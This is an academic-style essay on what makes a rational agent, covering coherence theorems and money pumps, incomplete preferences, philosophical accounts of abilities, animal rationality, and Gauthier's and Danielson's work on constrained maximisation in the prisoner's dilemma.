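Thornley (2023) rejects this assumption in *There are no coherence theorems*. The paper responds to a claim, common in writing on AI safety, that theorems prove that any agent who cannot be described as maximising expected utility will pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems people cite and found none that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies.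 Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's beliefs, not her preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments connect incomplete preferences with losses, but they are not theorems, because they rest on disputable assumptions. Thornley proposes that an agent could follow the policy of never choosing an option that is worse, by her own preferences, than one she has already turned down. After swapping the egg for the album, Ruth would not swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. In Gustafsson's pump, she would not pay $2 for the egg after refusing to pay $1, or pay a dollar for the album after refusing it for free. So if she turns down the first offer, she will end up with either the egg or the album and pay nothing. She prefers the free egg to paying $1 for it, and she doesn't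 prefer paying $1 for the egg to getting the album for free, so she turns the offer down.

Thornley also shows that the policy never requires an agent to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can work backwards from them. Suppose she gave up A, and the policy now stops her taking B because she prefers A to B, so she must take C. If she preferred B to C, she would also prefer A to C. Every possible result of giving up A would then be worse than A, and she would have foreseen this and kept A. Since she gave A up, she does not prefer B to C.

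Others have reached similar conclusions. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a formal choice rule meant to keep agents with incomplete preferences from taking any sequence of actions that foreseeably leaves them worse off. Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* begins with someone who cannot compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari, and argues that such a person can still be rational over a sequence of choices.

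A drawback of avoiding losses in this way is that Ruth has to remember what she has passed up and let it affect what she does now. If a cousin has the same preferences and an identical album but never owned an egg, she may trade her album for the egg minus a dollar, while Ruth may not, although they have the same possessions and face the same offer. Gustafsson would say that the egg Ruth gave up is a sunk cost and should no longer matter to her.

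The policy also works badly when something unexpected happens. Suppose the album burns the day after Ruth gets it, and the dealer offers her the egg back for a dollar. Accepting would leave her worse off than if she had kept the egg, but so would refusing. Either choice breaks the policy, and the sensible one is to pay. Thornley's proof excludes such cases by assuming that she knows the offers in advance. He can fairly say that if she loses money through ignorance, her preferences are not to blame.

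Another drawback is that Ruth's gaps affect her choices less and less. A reader commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that under Petersen's rule the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete. Under Thornley's policy this happens more gradually, because each time Ruth passes something up, she can no longer take certain other things. Someone watching her for long enough might find no sign of a gap. On the behavioural reading she would then have a complete ordering after all, which is most of what the defender of completeness wanted. On the mental reading she still has no ranking of the egg and the album, and her policy just lets her choose safely without one.

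If Gustafsson wanted to show only that people with gaps are bound to lose money, the policy answers him, because Ruth can follow it and keep her dollar. But he holds that rationality requires completeness. Suppose Ruth usually follows the policy but one day ignores it and pays. If the policy is optional, no single choice of hers was irrational, yet she has knowingly paid for something she could have had free. To explain where she went wrong, we must either blame her gap, as Gustafsson does, or say that the policy was binding and that the past does matter to what she should choose. The second explanation seems better. People often think it is foolish to buy back at a loss what they gave up a minute ago, and this is easier to believe than that Tom must be able to rank law against the clarinet.

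### Putting preferences in order

Gustafsson's comparison with a calculator makes completeness sound rather like a capacity, since what matters is that an agent can arrive at a ranking when she needs one. John Broome goes further in this direction by asking whether people can bring their preferences into order by reasoning.

It is fairly clear how reasoning works with beliefs. If Ruth believes that the clinic closes on Sundays and that today is Sunday, she can reason her way to the belief that the clinic is closed. Suppose instead that she prefers the ward to the clinic and the clinic to the ship, but has never compared the ward with the ship. She might reflect on these preferences and conclude that a rational person who had them would also prefer the ward to the ship. But that conclusion is a belief about what rationality requires, and she could hold it without having the preference, just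 as a smoker can believe that he ought to want to stop without wanting to.

She could also reason with the preferences themselves: "rather the ward than the clinic, rather the clinic than the ship, so rather the ward than the ship." If this is real reasoning, it ends in a preference and not just in a belief about one. It is easiest to understand if preferences are something like judgements about what is better, since she can infer one judgement from others. It is harder to understand if preferences are like thirst, as Hume thought, because a thirsty person does not become less thirsty by noticing that her thirst fits badly with her other desires.

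When Ruth's preferences run in a circle, she can work out by reasoning that something has to change, but not which preference to give up. To decide that, she has to go back to her reasons. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that people first evaluate the options by several separate standards, then weigh the standards against one another where they can, and then decide. On this model, preferences result from that process. Tom has a gap in his preferences because he can judge each career by its income, its security and the music in it, but cannot weigh these against each other. Their own example is someone who must choose between a democratic country where she may be very poor and a secure life in a country without political freedom.

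If this is right, the capacity to form and correct preferences is more basic than any particular ordering. Someone who notices that her preferences are circular and corrects them has shown this capacity, and she could not have shown it in the same way if her preferences had been consistent from the start. But the capacity need not produce a complete ordering. Tom may reason as well as anyone, and his reasons may still not settle which career to prefer.

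### Must a rational agent maximise expected utility?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote for researchers who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, many of whom had assumed that any sufficiently advanced system would act as if it maximised expected utility. One argument against this assumption is that rationality does not require completeness. Thornley took no position on whether it does, because he was asking what advanced systems will be like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, and say that his policy and Petersen's rule give strong reason to doubt that the past should not matter.

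They add that many decision theorists already require less than completeness. On this view, an agent's preferences only have to be coherently extendible, meaning that one could fill in the gaps without producing a contradiction. Tom meets this requirement because he could come to prefer either career without changing his other preferences. The stamp collector doesn't, because adding preferences would never turn her circular ones into an ordering.

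The economist Kotaro Suzumura worked out in 1976 exactly when it is possible to fill in the gaps. The condition is that

if X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁.

Suzumura consistency requires that if an agent finds each option in a chain at least as good as the next, she does not find the last strictly better than the first. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that rationality requires this but neither completeness nor transitivity. An agent might find A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, without having any view about A and C. She violates transitivity, but she has not contradicted herself. Gustafsson gives money-pump arguments for the same condition that do not assume completeness, so the two sides agree that rationality requires it. His main arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity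 all assume completeness, so they fail if rationality does not require it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that maximising expected utility is often too hard. Suppose a planner prefers road networks that allow a round trip of less than 1,000 kilometres through all their towns. A network of 20 towns has about 60 million billion possible round trips. Clever methods can handle a network of that size, but no known method is quick for every large one. Camara (2022), whose results they report, proved that for a wide class of utility functions, agents cannot feasibly compute choices that obey the axioms. Agents can aim for roughly what they want if they break the axioms, but if they obey them, they must give up on even coming close. This is a problem for Gustafsson's calculator, because a method of ranking any two options is of little use if it takes longer than the agent has.

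A defender may answer that a complete and consistent ordering can be an ideal even if nobody reaches it. Consistency seems good in beliefs, though nobody's beliefs are entirely consistent. But this answer works only if getting closer to the ideal is worthwhile, and here it may not be. An agent who makes her choices more coherent by ignoring what she originally wanted has made herself worse off by her own standards. It also isn't obvious that Tom would be more rational if he forced himself to rank the two careers, since he might only be pretending that his reasons determine a ranking when they don't.

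### What is left of coherence?

Money pumps cannot show that coherence is a condition of being an agent, because they work only on agents. The dealer needs someone who has preferences, understands his offers and acts on what she prefers. Gustafsson's four-step pump needs someone who can also reason backwards through every offer. If Ruth pays the dollar, she has shown most of the abilities on Lune's list. A money pump can prove at most that she would do better with different preferences, which is a claim about an ideal for agents.

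Completeness does not seem to be even that. A complete ordering is convenient because it lets an economist write down a utility function and saves an agent from having to remember what she has passed up, but Tom has no reason to think his gap is a mistake. The case for avoiding circles is better, because someone with circular preferences may have no best option, and a dealer can exploit her unless she is willing to act against what she prefers. The self-torturer is the hardest case for this view, but even his defenders think he should adopt a plan that stops him from following his circle to the end.

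Some coherence seems necessary for having preferences at all, at least if we ascribe preferences to make sense of what someone does. But the axioms require far more coherence than this. Someone could leave many pairs of options unranked and have a few cyclical preferences, and still be coherent enough to have preferences, provided that most of her choices made sense in terms of what she cared about.

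## Are capacity definitions circular, vague or too demanding?

If a rational agent's preferences can have gaps, and perhaps even a few cycles, the abilities that Lune and others list may seem a safer basis for a definition. That definition still requires an account of what an ability is, which is hard to give. While Ruth is asleep in bed, she still has the ability to run five kilometres, though nothing she is doing shows it. Defenders of a capacity account have to explain what makes this true of her without presupposing what a rational agent is.

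### What is an ability?

An old answer, which the philosopher G. E. Moore developed in 1912 from an idea of Hume's, is that people are able to do what they would do if they chose to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) states this "conditional analysis" in terms of trying:

S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

To check whether Ruth would run if she tried, we imagine a situation in which she tries and everything else is as close as possible to how it actually is. Then we ask whether she runs.

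Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, argues that the analysis fails in both directions. Suppose Ruth has cramp. If she tried to run tonight, she would stop after a few steps, but she hasn't lost the ability to run. Philosophers say the cramp only "masks" it. One might reply that she would run if she tried and nothing interfered. But the list of things that could interfere, such as ice or a panic attack, is endless. And if "interference" means whatever would stop her, the analysis becomes trivial, because anyone would succeed at anything if nothing stopped them, and so everyone would have every ability.

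A woman in a coma presents the opposite problem. She can't raise her arm, but to imagine her trying, we have to imagine her awake, and then she would succeed. The analysis therefore implies that she has an ability she lacks. We could also require that she be able to try, but this is a further ability. If we analyse it in the same way, we have to ask whether she would try if she tried to try, which doesn't explain that ability.

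Some abilities disappear when people try to use them. In one of Jaster's examples, Frieda can walk casually, but as soon as she intends to, she becomes self-conscious and walks stiffly. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, show that some problems of the conditional analysis return if we say instead that an able agent is disposed to succeed when she tries.

### Success in enough situations

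Jaster's own proposal is to look at many possible situations instead of one. An agent has the ability to A if this ratio is high enough:

(relevant situations in which she intends to A and does) / (relevant situations in which she intends to A).

Ruth's cramp now matters little, because she has it in only a few of the situations where she might run. Whether the woman in the coma has the ability depends on which situations we consider. If we consider only those where she is in a coma, she never intends anything, so there is no ratio to calculate and she lacks the ability. If we ask what her training allows her to do, we include situations where she is awake. In this sense, a juggler in a coma can still juggle. Philosophers say that she keeps a general ability but lacks the specific ability to juggle here and now. Frieda's case requires a small change to the proposal. Jaster allows the success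 to follow from a different intention, and Frieda usually walks casually when she simply intends to walk.

An agent's track record can differ from this success rate. If Ruth has run only twice, both times in a storm, her results are poor evidence of what she can do. A single success doesn't prove an ability either, since someone who intends to draw a red card from a shuffled pack will do so half the time by luck.

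We can't literally count possible situations, because there are infinitely many. Jaster suggests using measure theory, the mathematics of size, to compare whole regions of possibility, but admits that it is far from trivial to find the right measure for a given purpose. The choice can decide which of two agents is more able. Suppose that systems A and B carry medicines through hospitals. A delivers correctly in 95 of 100 familiar layouts and 30 of 100 altered ones, and B in 80 of each. If w is the share of relevant situations in which the layout is familiar, A's success rate is

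0.95w + 0.30(1 − w) = 0.30 + 0.65w,

and B's is always 0.80.

| Share of familiar layouts | A's success rate | B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 80% |
| 77% | about 80% | 80% |
| Half | 62.5% | 80% |
| None | 30% | 80% |

A hospital that never moves anything has good reason to call A more able, while a company that sends its machine to a new hospital every week should prefer B. They may agree about what each system would do and disagree only about which situations matter. A capacity account has to include altered layouts, since a capacity is an ability that a system keeps even in situations it never meets. But the account doesn't specify how unusual those situations may be, and failing in a flooded corridor wouldn't count against B. Anyone who compares A and B should therefore choose the range of situations beforehand, so that she can't pick whichever range gives the answer she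 wants.

Mayr and Vetter (2023), in *Adaptive abilities*, think that most accounts look too narrowly at whether agents succeed. They neglect adaptivity, which is a feature of how an agent exercises an ability. Imagine a system C that has only one fixed route, which happens to be clear in 80 of the 100 altered layouts. B reaches the same score by steering round obstacles. Their success rates are equal, but B seems to have an ability that C lacks. (Block's lookup table raised a similar doubt about systems that make good choices.)

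In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter proposes that a fragile vase is one that can break easily, with no need to mention a trigger. The usual view links each disposition to a trigger, so that a fragile vase is one that would break if someone struck it. If we treated abilities as Vetter treats dispositions, we could say that Frieda can easily walk casually, whatever would happen if she tried. But "easily" is no more precise than "often enough", so we would still have to choose a threshold.

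### Does the capacity account lead back to preferences?

On Lune's account, a rational agent can pick out the state it prefers and act to bring it about. To find out whether Ruth can do this, it seems we have to see whether she gets what she prefers. If abilities consist in success, and success consists in getting what one prefers, then a rational agent is just one that satisfies its preferences in enough situations, and the capacity account is no different from the preference-satisfaction account.

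However, most of the abilities on the lists have their own standards of success. Someone succeeds in foreseeing a consequence if what she expects would in fact happen, whether or not she wants it. Ruth may correctly foresee that she would be seasick on the cruise ship. Similarly, she succeeds in keeping to a plan if she carries it out, even if she later wishes she hadn't. Jaster does think that abilities are always relative to some end, but the end need not be the agent's own. It can come from biology, as with a heart that pumps blood, or from a designer, as with a toaster. An examiner can therefore set Ruth a task and judge the result without knowing how she ranks her jobs. (If she doesn't care about the task, her failure will prove little.)

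The objection has more force against the ability to act on one's preferences, which nobody can describe without mentioning preferences. The two accounts still differ, because on the capacity account Ruth's rationality depends on how she would act across a range of situations. One bad choice need not make her irrational, and she doesn't count as rational just because she gets what she wants by luck. Her preferences also don't have to be complete or transitive.

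The definition might also be circular in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes abilities as powers that relate agents to actions. If only agents have abilities, we can't explain what an agent is by saying that it has certain abilities. Jaster's ratio has a similar limitation, because it depends on what someone intends, and only an agent of some kind can intend anything. This limitation matters if we want to use the theory to define an agent, but it isn't a fault in a theory of what agents can do.

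One solution is to start with simpler powers. Jaster extends the proposal to powers such as hearing and digestion, where success means responding in the right way to some trigger and requires no intention. We could then define an agent as a system with enough of these powers, connected in the right way. Chai and Railton's list, which begins with detecting the environment, suits this approach. Another solution is to take agents with beliefs and desires for granted and say only which of them are rational. This was enough for Rawls, who was describing people.

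### Where does rational agency begin?

Jaster thinks that the context determines how often is often enough. An archer who hits the target half the time may count as able to hit it at a village fair but not at an Olympic trial. It can also matter how well someone does a thing, since two pianists may both get through a piece every time, one beautifully and the other badly. Jaster offers a toy model that combines the two:

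degree of ability = m × reliability + n × quality,

where the weights m and n depend on what we care about. So even a single ability has no one natural scale, and rational agency involves several abilities.

In a post on the LessWrong forum, SJ argues that agency is not a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects how the world is rather than our own interests. A commenter objected that agency may be as natural a kind as many other useful concepts in biology. SJ replied that the argument was inspired by Parfit's view of personal identity, which holds that once we know the other facts about someone, there is no deep further fact about whether they are still the same person. Similarly, once we know how a system makes decisions and acts on them, there may be nothing more to find out about whether it is an agent.

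A vague boundary does little harm when nobody needs a sharp one. The boundary between childhood and adulthood is vague, but the law needs a precise age, and many countries set it at eighteen. The preference-satisfaction account is less precise than it may seem. A set of preferences either obeys the axioms or does not, but few people's preferences obey all of them. If the account's defenders want to call ordinary people rational agents, they also have to say how closely a person's preferences must follow the axioms.

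Profiles like Dung's or Chai and Railton's let us compare systems without a threshold. But we also call something a rational agent to say that it makes sense to criticize its choices, and we can't tell from a list of ratings when it does. It seems best to decide this separately for each ability. Blaming someone for not planning makes sense only if she can plan, whatever her other abilities. Each ability still needs a rough threshold, but a borderline case then affects only one kind of criticism.

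Blaming someone for not planning makes sense only if she can plan, whatever her other abilities. Each ability still needs a rough threshold, but if it is unclear whether she can plan, only criticism of her planning is in doubt.

### Infants, animals and impaired adults

If a rational agent must be able to reflect on its reasons, as Korsgaard suggests, then infants, most or all animals and some adults with dementia are not rational agents. That may be acceptable for a demanding sense of "rational", but it is harder to believe that a chimpanzee never acts for a reason. Keil reports in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism* that the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock holds that animals can act for reasons and that their mental capacities differ from ours only in degree.

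Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that animals can act for reasons without full conceptual abilities, which would let them take a piece of information apart, recombine its elements and use them in any context. An animal may instead have "islands of practical rationality", contexts in which it has reasons of its own that it cannot apply elsewhere. To act for reasons, on her account, an animal must be able to pursue one end by different means and use one means for different ends, and it must be capable of making mistakes.

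Rats show how uneven this flexibility can be. They keep going to the place where food usually arrives even when going there stops the food from coming, but they press a lever less once pressing no longer brings food. When experimenters put rats off sugar by making them ill, the rats immediately went to the feeding place less often, but kept pressing the lever until they had come across the sugar again.

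Hurley also imagines a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C and infers that A dominates C, but might be unable to use the same reasoning to infer that one tree has more fruit than another. One could object that the monkey has not failed to apply a general rule, because it may be following a rule that covers only dominance. Hurley replies that the same puzzle arises for people, since any finite set of someone's inferences fits more than one rule.

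Her best example is a chimpanzee called Sheba, whom the psychologist Sarah Boysen studied. Sheba had to point to one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the sweets in that dish and Sheba got the rest, so she did best by pointing to the smaller amount, but she kept pointing to the larger one. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned, Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba went back to pointing to the larger amount.

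Perhaps Sheba understood the rule all along and couldn't stop herself from pointing at the bigger pile. Children under three have similar trouble when they can see which of two boxes holds chocolate but must point to the empty box to get the chocolate. Hurley thinks it more likely that the numerals gave Sheba a reason she did not otherwise have. In a later experiment, some pairs had sweets on one side and a numeral on the other. If the problem were self-control, these pairs should have been especially hard, because only one side was tempting. But three of the five chimpanzees did as well with them as with two numerals. Hurley accepts that the evidence is unsettled, but her argument requires only that reasons could be bound to a context.

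We can describe Sheba's island using Jaster's ratio, because her success rate is high if the relevant situations involve numerals and low if they involve sweets. But if we narrow the range of situations enough, almost anything has some ability, including a thermostat. Hurley excludes the thermostat because nothing about its simple control determines whether it has missed one target or hit another. She thinks a more complex system can make real mistakes if evolution or culture has also given it a function. However, a designer gives a thermostat a function too, so the complexity must make the difference, and she doesn't specify how much is enough.

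Even so, her argument shows how a capacity account can be less demanding. A man with dementia who can't plan his week may still prefer tea to coffee and know how to make it. He can rank outcomes and foresee consequences within a small part of his life, and his choices there can be reasonable or mistaken. A patient under anaesthetic keeps her general abilities. A newborn baby can acquire these abilities but doesn't yet have most of them, so a capacity account has to say that the baby is not yet a rational agent, which seems right.

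### Mistakes and missing abilities

Healthy adults also reason well in some areas and badly in others. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people saw four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and had to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The right choice is the D and the 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Between 90 and 95 per cent got this wrong, including people with training in logic. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that people do much better when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, and the task is to find cheats.

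Hurley says that people can reason about rules in general but don't always do so, and that what they can do with language is evidence of this. Concluding that most people lack the ability would be odd. Linguists call what someone is able to do her competence, and what she does on a particular occasion her performance. For example, a tired woman who garbles a sentence in her native language has not lost her competence in it.

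A capacity account needs the distinction between competence and performance to identify errors. If Ruth's competence were nothing more than her performance, she would have lacked the ability to choose well when she signed with the cruise line, and we could not criticise her, just as we cannot criticise Raz's pigeons.

Ruth is still a rational agent who made a mistake, whether or not she exercised her ability to choose. Philosophers disagree about whether she did. Some hold that people exercise an ability only when they succeed. Heering, in *Failure and Success in Agency*, argues against this from ordinary mistakes, such as spilling water or messing up a song. If he is right, Ruth may have exercised her ability badly, which fits Raz's view that we evaluate people by how well they use their rational capacities. On the other view, she had the ability but failed to exercise it.

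The distinction is easy to abuse because we can dismiss any failure as a slip. "If nothing interferes" had the same problem, since with enough excuses we could credit anything with any ability. To justify an excuse, we need to identify what went wrong and see whether the agent does better without it. If Ruth chooses well whenever nobody is flattering her, we have reason to blame the flattery. Similarly, someone might blame A's 70 failures in altered layouts on its wheels slipping on unfamiliar floors. If A delivers correctly once it has better tyres, it could find its way all along, but if it still drives to where the ward used to be, it lacks the ability.

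## Does rationality belong to single acts or to lasting dispositions?

On a capacity account, Ruth's rationality depends on how she would choose across many situations, so one foolish contract need not count heavily against her. Under expected-utility theory, each act is rational or irrational on its own, given what she prefers and believes at the time. But when results depend on what other people choose, someone who always picks the best act can get less of what she wants than someone with a certain disposition, or lasting tendency to act. Some philosophers have concluded that rationality belongs primarily to dispositions, or to the agents who have them.

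### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Ruth and a stranger called Paul agree online to swap textbooks by post. Each has to send a book before the other's could arrive, and they will never deal with each other again. Ruth would most like to receive Paul's book and keep her own. Her second choice is the swap, her third is that nobody sends anything, and her last is to send her book and get nothing back. Paul's preferences mirror hers. With Ruth's utility first in each pair, their situation is:

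| | Paul sends his book | Paul keeps his book |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth sends her book | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ruth keeps her book | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Paul sends his book, Ruth gets 3 by keeping hers and 2 by sending it. If he keeps his, she gets 1 by keeping hers and 0 by sending it. So she does better by keeping her book whatever he does, and the same is true of him. Both keep their books and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 from the swap.

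Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells who each gain by confessing, though both would be better off if neither did. Sending the book is called cooperating, and keeping it defecting. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, credits the philosopher David Gauthier with first pointing out, in 1969, that contracts have the same structure when no court can enforce them.

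According to Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen's *Philosophy of Game Theory*, one of the theory's main principles is that the payoffs include everything that may affect a player's choice, apart from her beliefs. Ruth's payoffs should therefore already reflect any honesty or guilt that might lead her to send the book. If guilt would spoil the free book for her, the 3 in the table should be lower, and she is not in a prisoner's dilemma. The puzzle concerns someone who still prefers the free book after taking her conscience into account.

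It also matters that Ruth and Paul deal with each other only once. If they swapped books every month, each would have a selfish reason to be reliable, because cheating would end an arrangement that benefits them both. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments for computer programs that played the game repeatedly, and a very simple program called Tit for Tat won both. It cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move.

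### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that a rational person would still send the book if she had the right sort of partner. He was replying to the Fool, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever that pays. Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for her given what others do, so she defects in every prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, and defects against everyone else.

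If people could read each other's dispositions perfectly, it would clearly be better to be a constrained maximiser than a straightforward one. Two constrained maximisers would swap books and get 2 each. A straightforward maximiser would get only 1, because nobody who saw her disposition would send her a book (except people who cooperate with everyone, whom Gauthier's comparison leaves out). A constrained maximiser would defect against a straightforward maximiser and also get 1, so she would never do worse.

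People are in fact only partly readable, or "translucent" in Gauthier's term. To find out when constrained maximisation is still advantageous, he set the best payoff at 1 and the worst at 0, and wrote u'' for mutual cooperation and u' for mutual defection. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for another constrained maximiser while he recognises her disposition and exploits her.

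Both types get u' if nothing special happens. A constrained maximiser gains u'' − u' when she meets another and they recognise each other, and loses u' when someone exploits her. Her expected utility is therefore

u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u' when he meets a constrained maximiser and exploits her, so he expects

u' + rq(1 − u').

The first is greater than the second exactly when

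p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u')).

The payoffs in Ruth's table become 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 on Gauthier's scale, so the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall for a cheat. The ratio must be above 11 if only a tenth are constrained maximisers, and above 2 even if almost everyone is.

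Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and p is 0.6. If q is 0.1, constrained maximisers expect 1.25 on the scale of Ruth's table and straightforward maximisers expect 1.10. If q rises to 0.3, straightforward maximisers do better, expecting 1.30 against 1.15. Gauthier therefore had a reason to think people should get better at judging one another's characters. His conclusion holds only under favourable conditions, but it is surprising that it holds at all, since a constrained maximiser knowingly gives up a better result each time she cooperates.

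The formula treats r as fixed, as though Ruth were choosing a disposition in a society where everyone else already had one. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument may apply only to a single newcomer joining a population of people who simply follow rules and are not rational actors themselves. If Ruth and Paul are both choosing dispositions, each has to consider what the other will choose. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.1, they expect:

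| | Paul becomes constrained | Paul stays straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth becomes constrained | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.9, 1.2 |
| Ruth stays straightforward | 1.2, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

Ruth should now become constrained if Paul does, and stay as she is if he stays as he is. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen describe a similar problem, the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a deer only together but either can catch a hare alone. Becoming constrained is like going after the deer. Both do best if both become constrained, but maximising alone doesn't settle whether they will. Gauthier's picture is still reasonable for a child who grows up among adults with settled characters. It is less convincing as an account of how a society of straightforward maximisers could reason its way to cooperation.

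### Danielson's four players

The philosopher Peter Danielson, whose work Lune drew on for his four conditions, tested these ideas by writing players as computer programs. Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), entered them in tournaments of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The programs could find out one another's strategies before they moved, so he did not need to estimate how well people judge character. Lune describes four of the players:

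- The unconditional defector defects against everyone.
- The unconditional cooperator cooperates with everyone.
- The conditional cooperator, modelled on Gauthier's constrained maximiser, cooperates with those who cooperate with it.
- The reciprocal cooperator cooperates only when this is both necessary and sufficient to get the other player to cooperate.

A conditional cooperator cooperates with someone who cooperates unconditionally, whereas a reciprocal cooperator defects, because it will get the other's cooperation anyway. Philipps compares them to two merchants, one who always sells at the fair price and one who does so only if the customer bargains for it.

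Suppose each player meets one player of every type, including its own, with the payoffs from Ruth's table:

| Player | Against defector | Against unconditional cooperator | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional defector | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Conditional cooperator | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
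| Reciprocal cooperator | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Both responsive players beat the defector, as Gauthier would expect. The reciprocal cooperator also beats Gauthier's candidate, but only because it exploits the unconditional cooperator. Without that player, the two responsive players tie at 5 and the defector gets 3.

Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". Danielson answered by looking at what happens to a whole society when successful types spread. Defectors can exploit only unconditional cooperators, so anyone who helps unconditional cooperators indirectly helps defectors. In a group with one defector, one unconditional cooperator and one conditional cooperator, the unconditional cooperator scores 4 and the other two score 5 each. If a reciprocal cooperator replaces the conditional one, the unconditional cooperator's score falls to 2, while the defector still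 scores 5 and the reciprocal cooperator scores 6. The unconditional cooperators should therefore die out sooner, and the defectors will then have nobody to exploit.

Gauthier had compared this to a farmer who kills all his rabbits so that the foxes will starve. Philipps thinks the reasoning becomes unacceptable once we imagine real people in place of rabbits, since we would be getting rid of the careless to deprive profiteers of their income. He concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. This is a serious problem for Gauthier and Danielson, who both hoped to justify morality this way. But it doesn't show that the reciprocal cooperator is irrational, and a definition of rational agency may have to include some morally monstrous agents.

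### Why Danielson thought rationality belongs to agents

Lune quotes two reasons Danielson gave for assessing players rather than their separate actions. First, no single action is best in a population with several types of player. Sending the book gets Ruth 2 from one partner and 0 from another, so she needs a set of actions for many meetings, and a player generates such a set. Second, he argued that actions don't exist without players, and that we can't evaluate an action without considering the player who produced it.

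An economist might reply to the first point that game theory already evaluates whole sets of actions. As Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen explain, a strategy in a game with several moves has to specify what the player would do at every point where it could be her turn, including points that her own earlier choices rule out. Someone who can see her partner's type can have a strategy such as "send the book to these people and not to those". This seems right, but Ruth would still not send her book. Once she knows that Paul will cooperate, her best single act is to defect, and the best strategy made up of such acts also requires defecting. Danielson's more controversial claim is that a player can be more rational because it does not always choose the best act.

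His second point proves less than he wanted. We may need to know something about Ruth to judge her act, such as what she believed about Paul, but it doesn't follow that her act is rational whenever it comes from a successful disposition. Which disposition is successful also depends on the game and on who else is playing.

Philipps illustrates the second kind of dependence with two Dutch farmers whose fields lie behind the same dike. When a storm tide is coming, someone has to reinforce the dike. Each farmer would prefer that the other do the work, but if neither does, the sea will flood them both. This is a game of Chicken. Suppose a farmer gets 3 if only his neighbour works, 2 if they share the work, 1 if he works alone and 0 if the dike breaks. If his neighbour is certain to stay at home, a conditional cooperator stays at home too and gets 0. A reciprocal cooperator does the same, because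 his working would not make the neighbour work. A farmer who gave in and worked alone would get 1. Philipps observes that the people who prosper in such games give in to tough opponents and hold out against soft ones.

No fixed rule for cooperating is therefore best everywhere, so it is hard to maintain that being rational consists in having a particular disposition of this kind. But the responsive players have an ability that the unconditional ones don't need. To follow its rule, the reciprocal cooperator has to find out whether the other player would cooperate if it cooperated, and whether the other player would cooperate if it didn't, and then act on the answer. This is an example of seeing how one state of affairs is related to another, in this case through somebody else's decision.

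Danielson described the successful player as "capable of" constraining itself in response to others so as to reach results that benefit both, and called it "substantively more rational" than a straightforward maximiser. The ability to respond to others can serve many dispositions. Someone who can tell how a neighbour will react can exploit trusting people, cooperate with reliable ones, or decide when to mend the dike alone. The ability's value doesn't depend on any one of these dispositions being best. Holding back from an available gain is a further ability, close to the one Rawls had in mind when he said that rational people can resist temptation.

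### Is it rational to keep the agreement?

Gauthier needed to show more than that being a constrained maximiser is useful. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines Gauthier's argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the highest utility one can get in practice. Second, once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Most critics have concentrated on the second step.

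Parfit thought that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In an example he took from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, then says that he loves his children and that the robber should go ahead and kill them. The robber sees that threats have become useless. Taking the drug may well have been the most rational thing to do, but what the man says and does under its influence is still irrational. A useful disposition does not, in general, make the acts it produces rational.

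Gauthier could reply that Ruth understands what she is doing when she sends her book and can explain why people like her do better than cheats, while the drugged man has temporarily lost his ability to deliberate. This is a fair reply, but it depends on Ruth still having that ability. Both of them have a disposition that serves their interests, so usefulness cannot be what makes her rational and him not.

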